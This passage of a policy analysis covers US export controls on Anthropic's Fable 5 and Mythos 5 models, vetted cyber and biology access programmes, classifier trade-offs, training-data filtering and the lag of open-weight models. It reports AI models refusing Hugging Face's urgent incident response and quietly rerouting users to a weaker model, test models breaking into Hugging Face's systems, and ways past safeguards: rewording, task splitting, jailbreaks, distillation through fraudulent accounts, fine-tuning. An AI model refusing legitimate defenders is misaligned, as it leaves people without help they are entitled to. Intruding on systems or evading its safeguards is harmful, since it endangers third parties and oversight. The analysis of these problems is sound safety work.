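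The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, nineteen days after the order. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations while Anthropic negotiated access for its other partners, some of them foreign.

### Is remote use of a model an export?

The Commerce Department usually changes export rules by publishing a regulation. It can also send one company an "is informed" letter, which tells the company it needs a licence and takes effect immediately, with no public comment. Officials had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

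Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the June 12 letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation allows the Commerce Department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

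That regulation is a poor match for an order that covered foreigners of every nationality. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls the choice odd and notes that the letter did not name any military intelligence use the models made possible. Officials could reply that a control on Chinese users alone would be easy to evade, because a Chinese intelligence service would probably not open an account under its own name. But the same reasoning would justify a worldwide ban on almost any online service that a hostile government might want.

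The order applied inside Anthropic's own offices because of the "deemed export" rule, which treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The regulations Daniel Bernstein challenged contained the same principle. Permanent residents do not count as foreign. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, overstate the effect when they say that such a ban locks most engineers at American labs out of their own models. They rely on the fact that up to 70 percent of technical staff are foreign-born, but that figure includes citizens and permanent residents, whom the order did not cover. Still, Rozenshtein observes that a ban on foreign staff could exclude some of the people needed to fix the safeguards.

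It is less clear what Anthropic was exporting to its customers. Rozenshtein considers three possible answers.

- The weights are the easiest to treat as controlled technology. But customers of a hosted model never receive them, so a control on weights would reach foreign employees and hardly any customers.
- Particular answers from the model might count, because export law covers information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some hacking tools are controlled. This would justify blocking dangerous answers. It would justify blocking all foreign use only if the safeguards could not be trusted to stop them.
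- Any use of the running model might count. This fits the order best and has the weakest support in earlier practice.

In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security said that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no underlying technology or source code. Companies relied on those opinions, which were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let the bureau regulate remote access. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that the bureau lacked this power. The opinions are stronger evidence of that, because legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that an agency already has.

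Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued over the order on June 23, The Next Web (2026) reported. It argued, among other things, that the Commerce Department had exceeded its authority. The government lifted the controls a week later, which ended the shutdown without settling whether the department had the power to order it.

### How dangerous was the bypass?

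David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, publicly made the administration's case. According to his account, which Rozenshtein quotes, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that the bypass allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and it refused. Another official told Politico that the government had turned to export controls only after "begging them for hours" to cooperate. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports a similar complaint from a senior official.

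Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the demonstration it had seen found a few minor software flaws that were already known. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published after two weeks of review, reported that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tested could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year.

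These tests are good evidence about the reported finding, although Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders supported the company's position in an open letter. But Anthropic's second statement describes a more serious finding than its first, which had not mentioned the exploit code. The tests also could not show what a better bypass might obtain. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic says finds and exploits flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. An official who learned of one way around the safeguards could reasonably wonder whether there were others. However, Anthropic reported that its own teams and outside testers, including American and British government bodies, had together spent thousands of hours on the safeguards before the release. It said no tester had found a method that unlocked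 a wide range of cyber capabilities.

Some facts remain in dispute. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that officials also feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, but the report relied on a single source, and Anthropic said the government had never raised the matter.

Hoefer identifies a deeper disagreement about when a model should be controlled. Under one approach, officials control a model only if it lets an adversary do something that other available tools do not. Under the other, they control any model with a sensitive capability, even if other tools offer it too. Anthropic argued from the first approach, and on its evidence a blocked attacker could have obtained the same help elsewhere, so the shutdown prevented little harm and blocked all the benefit. There is a serious argument for the second approach too. Nobody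 can recall a capability once it has spread, so waiting for proof that it is new may mean acting too late. The second approach is also much easier to administer, because almost any frontier model has some capability that officials could call sensitive, while judging what is new requires up-to-date knowledge of every comparable model in the world.

The government did have specialists who could make such judgments. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests frontier models under agreements with their developers, but it has no power to restrict them. The Bureau of Industry and Security can restrict them but is not mainly a testing body. The Atlantic Council proposes that the bureau act only on a written finding from the center, and that emergency orders expire after thirty days unless officials produce new evidence. That limit would not have shortened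 the Fable 5 shutdown, but it would have prevented officials from keeping the order in force indefinitely without new evidence.

Relations between Anthropic and the government were already bad. Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. The government reportedly did not plan similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. Without published criteria, outsiders could not rule out that officials had acted out of spite, though none of this proves that they did.

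### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic trained a new safety classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also refuses harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic says the government's testers judged both the old and new safeguards to be extremely strong.

The company also made four broader commitments.

- Government evaluators will get earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on them.
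- Anthropic will tell officials quickly about significant bypasses and patterns of misuse.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint security research.
- It will work toward a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of bypasses. One of the scale's four criteria is how much a bypass lets the user do beyond what already available tools allow, which would make Anthropic's side of the argument part of the standard.

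In his letter lifting the controls, Lutnick described the terms somewhat differently. According to the Atlantic Council, he wrote that the company had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. The two sides negotiated in private, so other developers cannot tell which of these promises persuaded the government, or what the government would ask of them.

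### Lost access and rival models

The interruption is well documented. Organisations that used Mythos 5 for defence lost access for two weeks, and those outside the approved American group waited longer. Businesses that used Fable 5 through the large cloud platforms lost access when Anthropic's direct customers did. Woodward and Rogoyski report that some had built the models into their daily operations and had to stop mid-task, usually with no claim to compensation.

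It is harder to say how much this weakened anyone's security. Anthropic mainly argued that other models could do the same routine defensive work, which implies that defenders could have switched to those models for that work. Users of Mythos 5 probably lost more, since Anthropic considered it better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws.

Allied governments noticed how quickly the models had become unavailable. President Macron of France warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. A commentator for CEPA, a foreign policy institute, says that European and Asian customers are now looking for "less erratic sources". That is plausible, but the commentator gives no figures to support it.

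Competitors soon offered alternatives. On June 13 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and advertised it as available across borders. The next day, Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model built on one from the Chinese company Alibaba. Japan's Sakana AI promoted its Fugu Ultra as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser treat all three as responses to the American order. Sakana's slogan plainly was. But the Z.ai and Rio models appeared within days of the order, and a competitive model takes longer than that to train, so the order can have influenced only their timing and marketing.

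Graylin and Rosenwasser also cite usage figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models. Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2 percent of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61 percent of the traffic among its top models in 2026. The shift began well before the order, and their article appeared on the day Fable 5 came back. The figures therefore provide little evidence about what the shutdown did. OpenRouter's users can also switch models unusually easily, so their behavior is a poor guide to how banks or ministries would respond.

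### The comparison with GPS

Woodward and Rogoyski compare the episode with satellite navigation. Until 2000 the United States deliberately added errors to the civilian signal of its Global Positioning System (GPS), so that ordinary receivers could be wrong by as much as 100 metres while military ones stayed accurate. Like the division between Fable 5 and Mythos 5, this gave the public a limited version and reserved the full one for approved users. Civilians corrected the errors by comparing the signal with the known position of a ground station, and the US Coast Guard even broadcast the corrections.

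The United States then stopped adding the errors but could still deny the signal in a crisis. The European Union approved its own system, Galileo, in 2002 and opened the first services in 2016. Russia and China also have their own systems. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the mere possibility of denial led even friendly countries to spend a combined tens of billions of dollars on duplicate systems.

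Europe is the best evidence for this. European governments had been allied with the United States for half a century and still did not want to depend on its goodwill, though they also hoped to build up their own space industry. Russia and China are weaker evidence, because both would have wanted a system for their armed forces however generous the Americans were, and Russia's dates from the Soviet period. The duplication was partly useful, since modern phones combine signals from several systems to get a more reliable position.

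A government that fears losing access to American AI can switch to another supplier's model within days, whereas Europe waited more than a decade for Galileo. But it would struggle to build its own equivalent. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier AI, and they see no other country on a credible path to independence. For most governments, the realistic alternatives to an American model are another American model or a Chinese one.

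### Later uses of the power

The June order soon influenced a second developer. On June 26 OpenAI began releasing its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026) reports that the company agreed to let the administration screen users. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe this as an extension of the restrictions on Anthropic. OpenAI presented it as a short-term step, taken at the government's request while officials worked out the voluntary review process that a June 2 presidential order had called for. Even if the request was legally voluntary, OpenAI had good reason to accept it, because a competitor had just lost its main product. A writer for Tech Policy Press calls the result "a de-facto licensing regime".

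In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule on remote use of computing power. It regulates the chips in foreign data centers that serve Chinese companies, but does not treat conversations with a hosted model as exports. It also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, eighteen months after officials had announced its end. According to Morrison Foerster, the repeal removed the export category for model weights and its published threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The 2018 law that Lutnick had cited in his letter to Anthropic remained in force.

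## Can developers separate harmful from beneficial uses of a general-purpose model?

Anthropic released one model as both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, trying to give the public most of the model's capabilities and reserve the rest for vetted defenders. This plan depends on being able to separate harmful from beneficial uses and to see how people use the model, two of the conditions that helped channeling work in the past.

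Harmful and beneficial uses are easier to separate for drugs because a drug comes with a stated use. Thalidomide also had one main danger, harm to a fetus, and doctors could check for that risk with a pregnancy test. A general-purpose model has no stated use and no single danger. People use the same weights to write wedding speeches, accounting software and code that breaks into computers.

A defender and an attacker may both ask a model to find flaws in a web server's code and then to write an exploit that proves a flaw is real. Their actions differ only after the model has answered. The Wassenaar Arrangement's controls on intrusion software faced the same problem. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) calls cybersecurity "inherently dual use" and gives this as the reason the company's public models block most cyber work. A few requests, such as one for help spreading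 ransomware through a hospital, are easier to judge because defenders don't need to do this.

Developers who host their models can record every request and answer, whereas officials who licensed encryption learned only who had bought a product. But developers can't see what a user does with an answer, and an attacker can split a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces or spread it over several accounts.

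### The safety margin

A safety classifier typically estimates how dangerous a request looks, and the developer sets the threshold for blocking it. A lower threshold lets fewer attacks through but blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic describes a range from clearly benign requests, through ambiguous ones such as finding vulnerabilities, to clearly harmful ones such as building a chain of exploits. Its classifiers block the ambiguous and harmful requests, as well as a "safety margin" of requests that are probably benign. Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

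The margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request so that it gets past the safeguards. A minor jailbreak may only unlock requests inside the margin, which were probably harmless. Anthropic thinks all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June 2026 were minor in this sense. It expects people to find more serious ones, and thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant.

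Overcautious models can fail people who need help urgently. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models in its response, but they refused, so it turned to an open Chinese model (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*). The refusals delayed Hugging Face's response without stopping an attacker.

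Users also need to know when a safeguard has been applied. At first, if a request looked like an attempt to train another model on Fable 5's answers, the system passed it to the older model without telling the user. AI researchers objected, and Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible two days after the release, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). A researcher who doesn't know about the switch may mistake the weaker model's answers for the stronger one's.

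### Why most alarms are false

When misuse is rare, even a very accurate classifier mostly flags innocent requests. In a hypothetical set of 1,000,000 requests, 100 are malicious. A classifier that catches 99 percent of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest would flag 99 malicious requests and 9,999 innocent ones.

correct alarms = 0.99 × 100 = 99

false alarms = 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999

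Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct. A wider margin might also catch the last malicious request but flag 5 percent of the harmless ones, raising false alarms to 49,995. The developer would then block about 40,000 more legitimate requests to stop one more attack. That could be worthwhile to prevent a power grid shutdown, but hardly to prevent a minor fraud.

Attackers can also try again, so a safeguard that stops 99 percent of attempts is less safe than it sounds. Someone who rewords a request 100 times, with an independent 1 percent chance of success each time, has a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. Developers can respond by monitoring accounts as well as single requests, since most people rarely trigger a cyber classifier. But security professionals may trigger it every day, so this method works badly for them unless the developer knows who they are.

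Vetting users can prevent many false alarms, but it can also let more malicious requests through. Suppose security professionals cause 9,000 of the 9,999 false alarms because their work resembles an attack. If the developer checks their identity and lifts the block for them, only 999 false alarms remain. But suppose five of the 100 malicious requests also come from people who passed the vetting. The classifier screens only the other 95 and catches about 94, so six malicious requests get through instead of one. Perfect vetting would avoid this increase, but careless vetting could be very harmful because vetted users get the most dangerous capabilities.

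### Anthropic's vetted access

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to let the organisations behind critical software use Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, to find and fix flaws. It began with about 50 partners, according to *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026). The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries joined later. A second programme gave vetted security teams less powerful models with fewer blocks.

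In October 2026 Anthropic merged the two programmes into one with three tiers (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*).

| Tier | Who can join | What members can do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Infrastructure operators such as regional hospitals, small security firms, open-source maintainers, researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Respond to attacks, take malware apart, find and confirm flaws | Anthropic, usually within days |
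| Red Team Access | Organisations only | Also carry out authorised test attacks, but not deploy ransomware or damage physical systems | Anthropic, within weeks |
| Specialized Access | Existing Glasswing members and organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids or interbank transfers | Work with the fewest blocks | Anthropic together with the US government |

Anthropic tested the tiers on simulated multi-stage attacks. The safeguards stopped the public model at the first prompt every time, and stopped the Defense Access version in 46 of 50 trials. They never stopped the Red Team version, which completed 34 of the 50 attacks, the same success rate as a model with no safeguards. A stolen Defense Access account would therefore be of limited use to an attacker. Safety at the Red Team tier depends mainly on whether Anthropic admitted the right organisations and notices when one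 of them misbehaves. To help it detect misbehaviour, Anthropic requires members to let it keep records of their use, although it planned to offer an alternative without data retention.

### OpenAI's Astra and Google's Argon

OpenAI announced similar limits for its Astra model in September 2026. Astra was the first model OpenAI planned to release that met the company's "critical" threshold for cyber capability, meaning that under the right conditions it can find and exploit unknown flaws without human oversight. During one internal test, it found and exploited two such flaws.

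Forlini reports that OpenAI first gave Astra's full cyber capabilities only to a small group of testers, including the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI would not name the companies. It decides when to admit more users, and said it would do so once it was confident that the model helped defenders without helping attackers too much. In one cyber evaluation, Astra refused 91.5 percent of inappropriate requests, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI presented this as better resistance to misuse. The figure doesn't measure how often Astra refuses legitimate requests, and OpenAI acknowledged that the model might also turn away legitimate defenders.

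Google followed at the start of October with Gemini 4 Argon, then its most powerful model. It released the model first to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts and voluntarily gave the US government early access, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) calls the trusted access scheme the Fairwind Program. Kanchwala's *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* reports that paying developers and AI Ultra subscribers were to get access next, but Google gave no date for a general release. The experts had only just received the model, so there were no results yet.

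Google's phased release mainly gives defenders a head start, while Anthropic's tiers are meant to keep some capabilities from the public indefinitely. Vetting can be less accurate in a phased release, because a wrongly excluded defender only has to wait. But the head start is useful only if defenders fix their systems before everyone else gets the model.

### What defenders found and what they fixed

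AI models have become very good at finding software flaws. On CyberGym, an academic test of this skill, the best results rose from under 20 percent at the start of 2025 to over 85 percent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Todd reports that Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026, including more than 33,000 that they rated critical or high-severity. Those numbers come from a survey of some of the partners, fewer than half of whom disclosed how many flaws they had patched.

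The Firefox browser is the clearest success. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 22 flaws in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian, writes in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that the Firefox team then fixed 271 bugs in a single release with Mythos Preview. But Firefox has a professional security team, while many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers.

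Progress has been much slower in open-source software as a whole, where Anthropic runs its own searches and publishes the results. By November 2, 2026, its models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, of which 7,349 appeared in its public ledger. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports how the security company VulnCheck sorted those entries:

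- 217 flaws marked as fixed
- 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers but not marked as fixed
- 193 not yet reported
- 1,654 duplicates
- 419 withdrawn

The figure of 217 patched flaws is probably too low. Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) lists 629 patched flaws out of 5,087 reported. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that the larger number includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never answered the report, while only 217 are marked "fixed" in the ledger. Neither number includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products.

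On the more generous count, maintainers had patched about one reported flaw in eight by November, up from one in sixteen in late May. Many of the reports were recent, and patches take time. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports less progress. Between early September and early November, the total number of findings grew by almost 12,000, while the number marked as fixed grew by 15. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, which may explain its harsh tone, but on either count most reported flaws remained open.

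The delay begins with checking candidate flaws. Anthropic pays six outside firms to do this, and they had confirmed 94 percent of the 6,376 they reviewed, but those were only a sixth of the candidates. In October the company began offering maintainers a free scanning service and sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to projects that had asked for them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the first 34 he assessed, 19 were not security flaws, six were minor and nine were still undecided. Curl is only one project, but its example shows how unchecked reports leave maintainers to separate real flaws from false ones.

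So far, AI has helped less with repairing software flaws than with finding them. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) tested patches for six serious flaws, written by the versions of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 available to vetted security teams. Few of the patches closed every known route of attack without changing how the program behaved. Some passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place. Six difficult flaws are a small sample, and newer models may do better, but the experiment suggests that skilled engineers still have to check the repairs.

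Krikorian and the Stimson Center conclude that governments worry too much about who can use the models and too little about patching. The Stimson Center notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget. The center accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, the first model of its kind, but warns that lasting limits would concentrate power in a few companies and agencies. The slow pace of repair supports their point about patching, but it doesn't show that restricting access was a mistake, because attackers with the same model would have looked for the same unpatched flaws.

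Figures on attacks don't settle the matter either. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 publicly catalogued flaws whose discovery was credited to Anthropic. But attackers exploit only a small share of all known flaws, and Todd reports a similar rate for AI-discovered flaws in general. The low number could mean that the restrictions worked or that the flaws were unattractive to attackers.

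### Vetted access in biology

OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug research, in April 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) says that an organisation seeking access must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and limit the model to approved staff. OpenAI judges the applications. At first it accepted only US business customers, including the drug companies Amgen and Moderna, and in September it opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide.

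OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two levels of access. The Discovery tier covers everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, and OpenAI monitors it more strictly than the Research tier. The Research tier gives access to stronger models and requires a separate approval. Members of either tier may use the model only for internal work and may not offer it to outsiders through their own products, which would leave OpenAI unable to tell who was using it.

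A related programme supports defence against epidemics. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, the programme's partners include Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which is working on treatments for emerging biological threats, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which wants to speed up vaccine development.

The reported results so far are mostly test scores. In a trial with the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics, GPT-Rosalind predicted how unpublished RNA sequences would function. The best of its ten attempts ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts, and on a second task, designing sequences, it reached about the 84th. Taking the best of ten attempts somewhat overstates how well the model usually performs. New drugs typically take 10 to 15 years to go from choosing a target to approval, so it will be a long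 time before anyone can measure the benefit to patients.

OpenAI's general-purpose models also contain a great deal of biological knowledge. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. The model scored about 61 percent on a practical virology test, on which human experts average about 22 percent. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) also examined OpenAI's two layers of safeguards separately: training the model to refuse dangerous requests, and external classifiers that block them.

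An early version refused only about 2 percent of requests for help evading DNA order screening when its classifiers were switched off. Earlier models tested the same way had refused every time. SecureBio reported the problem at the end of October, and OpenAI supplied a corrected version that refused all such requests. Versions with full safeguards had refused them throughout.

The classifiers would therefore still have protected ordinary users, as long as nobody found a way around them. But developers sometimes switch classifiers off for vetted users, which leaves the model's own refusals as the main protection. The test is an encouraging sign for outside evaluation, since SecureBio found the weakness before release and OpenAI corrected it. It also shows that a safeguard can disappear between model versions, so each new version needs its own tests.

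### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model instead of blocking dangerous answers. Before training, software searches the text for passages on topics such as making a virus more dangerous and removes them. A jailbreak can then extract much less dangerous information, and the protection remains even if someone else obtains the weights. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reports that more than 100 scientists called in early 2026 for tighter controls on the sensitive biological data that developers use to train AI.

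In August 2025 researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, and Britain's AI Security Institute trained several models of about 7 billion weights on text filtered to remove material related to biological weapons. The models did poorly on questions about that subject but as well as unfiltered models on unrelated ones. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of relevant text. This restored far less of it than the same approach did in models whose developers had tried to remove the knowledge after training. But the filtered models could still use the information when the researchers put it in the prompt. A filtered model that can search the web may therefore find much of what its developer removed.

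Anthropic reported a similar experiment in the same month. Filtering lowered a model's score on a multiple-choice test of harmful knowledge from 33.7 to 30.8 percent and hardly changed its performance on harmless tasks. Guessing would score 25 percent, so filtering removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Even without filtering, the model scored only about 9 points above guessing, so the result is weaker evidence of how filtering would affect a frontier model.

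Removing individual words and phrases from training data may work better than removing whole documents. In January 2026, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford tested this on medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They estimated that their largest filtered model was as weak in medicine as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. The effect grew with model size, which is promising, but their largest model was still tiny compared with a frontier model. A more capable model might also work out the missing facts from related science left in its training data.

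Further training can undo some of the protection gained by filtering a model's training data. Evo 2 is a published model that learns from DNA instead of ordinary text, and its developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data. Other researchers later restored part of the missing ability by training the model on such viruses. That takes data and skill, so the filter still stops casual misuse.

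Filtering also takes the knowledge away from everyone, including vaccine researchers. A developer could train a second, unfiltered model for vetted users, but at considerable expense. In December 2025, researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme tested a possible alternative: confining a subject to one part of the network during training so that the developer can delete that part afterwards. A single training run could then produce both a public version and a complete one. The researchers had tested the method only on very small models.

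Filtering training data doesn't help much with cybersecurity. Biological weapons involve specialised facts that most users never need, but the ability to find software flaws comes largely from being good at programming. A developer that filtered out enough code to prevent it would also make the model worse at programming, which is one of the main reasons people pay for it.

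## Can access be controlled when other models are available?

Classifiers, vetting and filtered training data protect only the models whose developers use them. An attacker turned away by OpenAI can try another developer's model, much as foreign buyers in the 1990s could choose encryption products made outside the United States. These safeguards achieve more if users can't easily get AI elsewhere, if the alternatives are much weaker, and if mistakes can still be corrected.

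### Five control points

Governments and companies can control AI at five points between the chip factory and the finished service.

- Chipmaking equipment. The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest details on advanced chips, and since 2019 the Dutch government has kept it from shipping them to China. Without such machines a country may need many years to make competitive chips, but it can still import chips or rent them abroad.
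- Advanced chips. A few companies, led by Nvidia, design them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them. A shortage of chips limits how many large models a country's developers can train and how many customers they can serve. It hardly affects someone who wants to run one finished model.
- Data centers. The clusters that train frontier models use as much electricity as a town, so they are hard to hide, and their operators can check who rents them.
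- Weights. A developer that keeps its weights secret decides who can use the model. It loses that power for good if it publishes the weights or a thief copies them.
- Hosted access. The developer can refuse a single request or close a single account. This is the most precise of the five controls, but it covers only that developer's own models.

Equipment, chips and large data centers, like uranium enrichment plants, are physical, scarce and held by few parties. But a bomb always needs roughly the same amount of plutonium, while the computing power needed for a given level of AI ability keeps falling. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an estimate that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, a leading model of 2022, fell more than 280-fold in two years. Controlling chips can therefore delay access to a capability but probably can't prevent it permanently.

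### Have chip controls slowed Chinese developers?

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. It has since loosened some restrictions and tightened others. The January 2026 rule on Nvidia's H200 kept the presumption of denial for the company's more powerful chips. The November rule covers foreign data centers that serve Chinese companies.

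The best evidence that the controls have had an effect is how little computing power China has. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China. That is a small share for the world's second-largest economy, which has several leading AI developers. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on high-end chips and had never been money. The controls don't explain the whole gap, because American cloud companies have also spent far more than anyone else.

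The quality of Chinese models is evidence against the effectiveness of export controls. Gomes points to DeepSeek's R1, which rivalled leading American models in January 2025, as proof that the controls cannot prevent the development of highly capable models. But DeepSeek had trained the model underlying R1 on H800 chips, which Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 rules and which the United States did not restrict until late 2023. R1 therefore shows that the first version of the rules had a gap, but it is weaker evidence about the later versions. The Chinese models of 2026 are a better test of those, and the best of them trail the best American models by only a few months.

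Smuggling has also weakened the controls. Gomes describes a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, before the US Justice Department broke it up. Nvidia was then selling more than $30 billion of data-center products every quarter, so this network alone made little difference, though others may have gone undetected.

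Chinese developers may also have kept up partly by copying American models. The Republican chairmen of two congressional committees write in a November 2026 report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect answers from American models and reproduce their abilities. Copying answers takes less computing power than discovering how to produce them. If the chairmen are right, the gap is narrow partly because access to hosted models is weakly controlled, and chip controls could be working as intended even though Chinese models follow closely. The chip controls have probably limited how much Chinese companies can train and how many people they can serve, but they have not kept the best Chinese models far behind.

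### How far behind are open-weight models?

Researchers measure the lag between open-weight and closed models by finding when a closed model first reached the open-weight model's score on a set of tests. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this with an index of general ability. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

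These figures depend on the day of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and the lag grows daily until a better open model appears. The lag at release shows no clear trend, since Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95. Raschka also notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

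Open models seem to trail further in hacking than in general ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, puts the lag in hacking at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. AISI tested models on 70 short cybersecurity tasks and on attacks against simulated computer networks. On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On a long network attack, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months before GLM-5.2. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 in cyber ability.

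In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, 2026) used different tests and found that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, which Claude Mythos Preview had been the first model to do about five months earlier.

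The most recent result comes from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 8, 2026), which reported that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the earlier ones. Neither completed the hardest of the institute's networks. Mythos 5 was one of the two models that the Commerce Department's June order had tried to keep from foreigners. Less than five months after that order, anyone in the world could download a model that did about as well on these tests.

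### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

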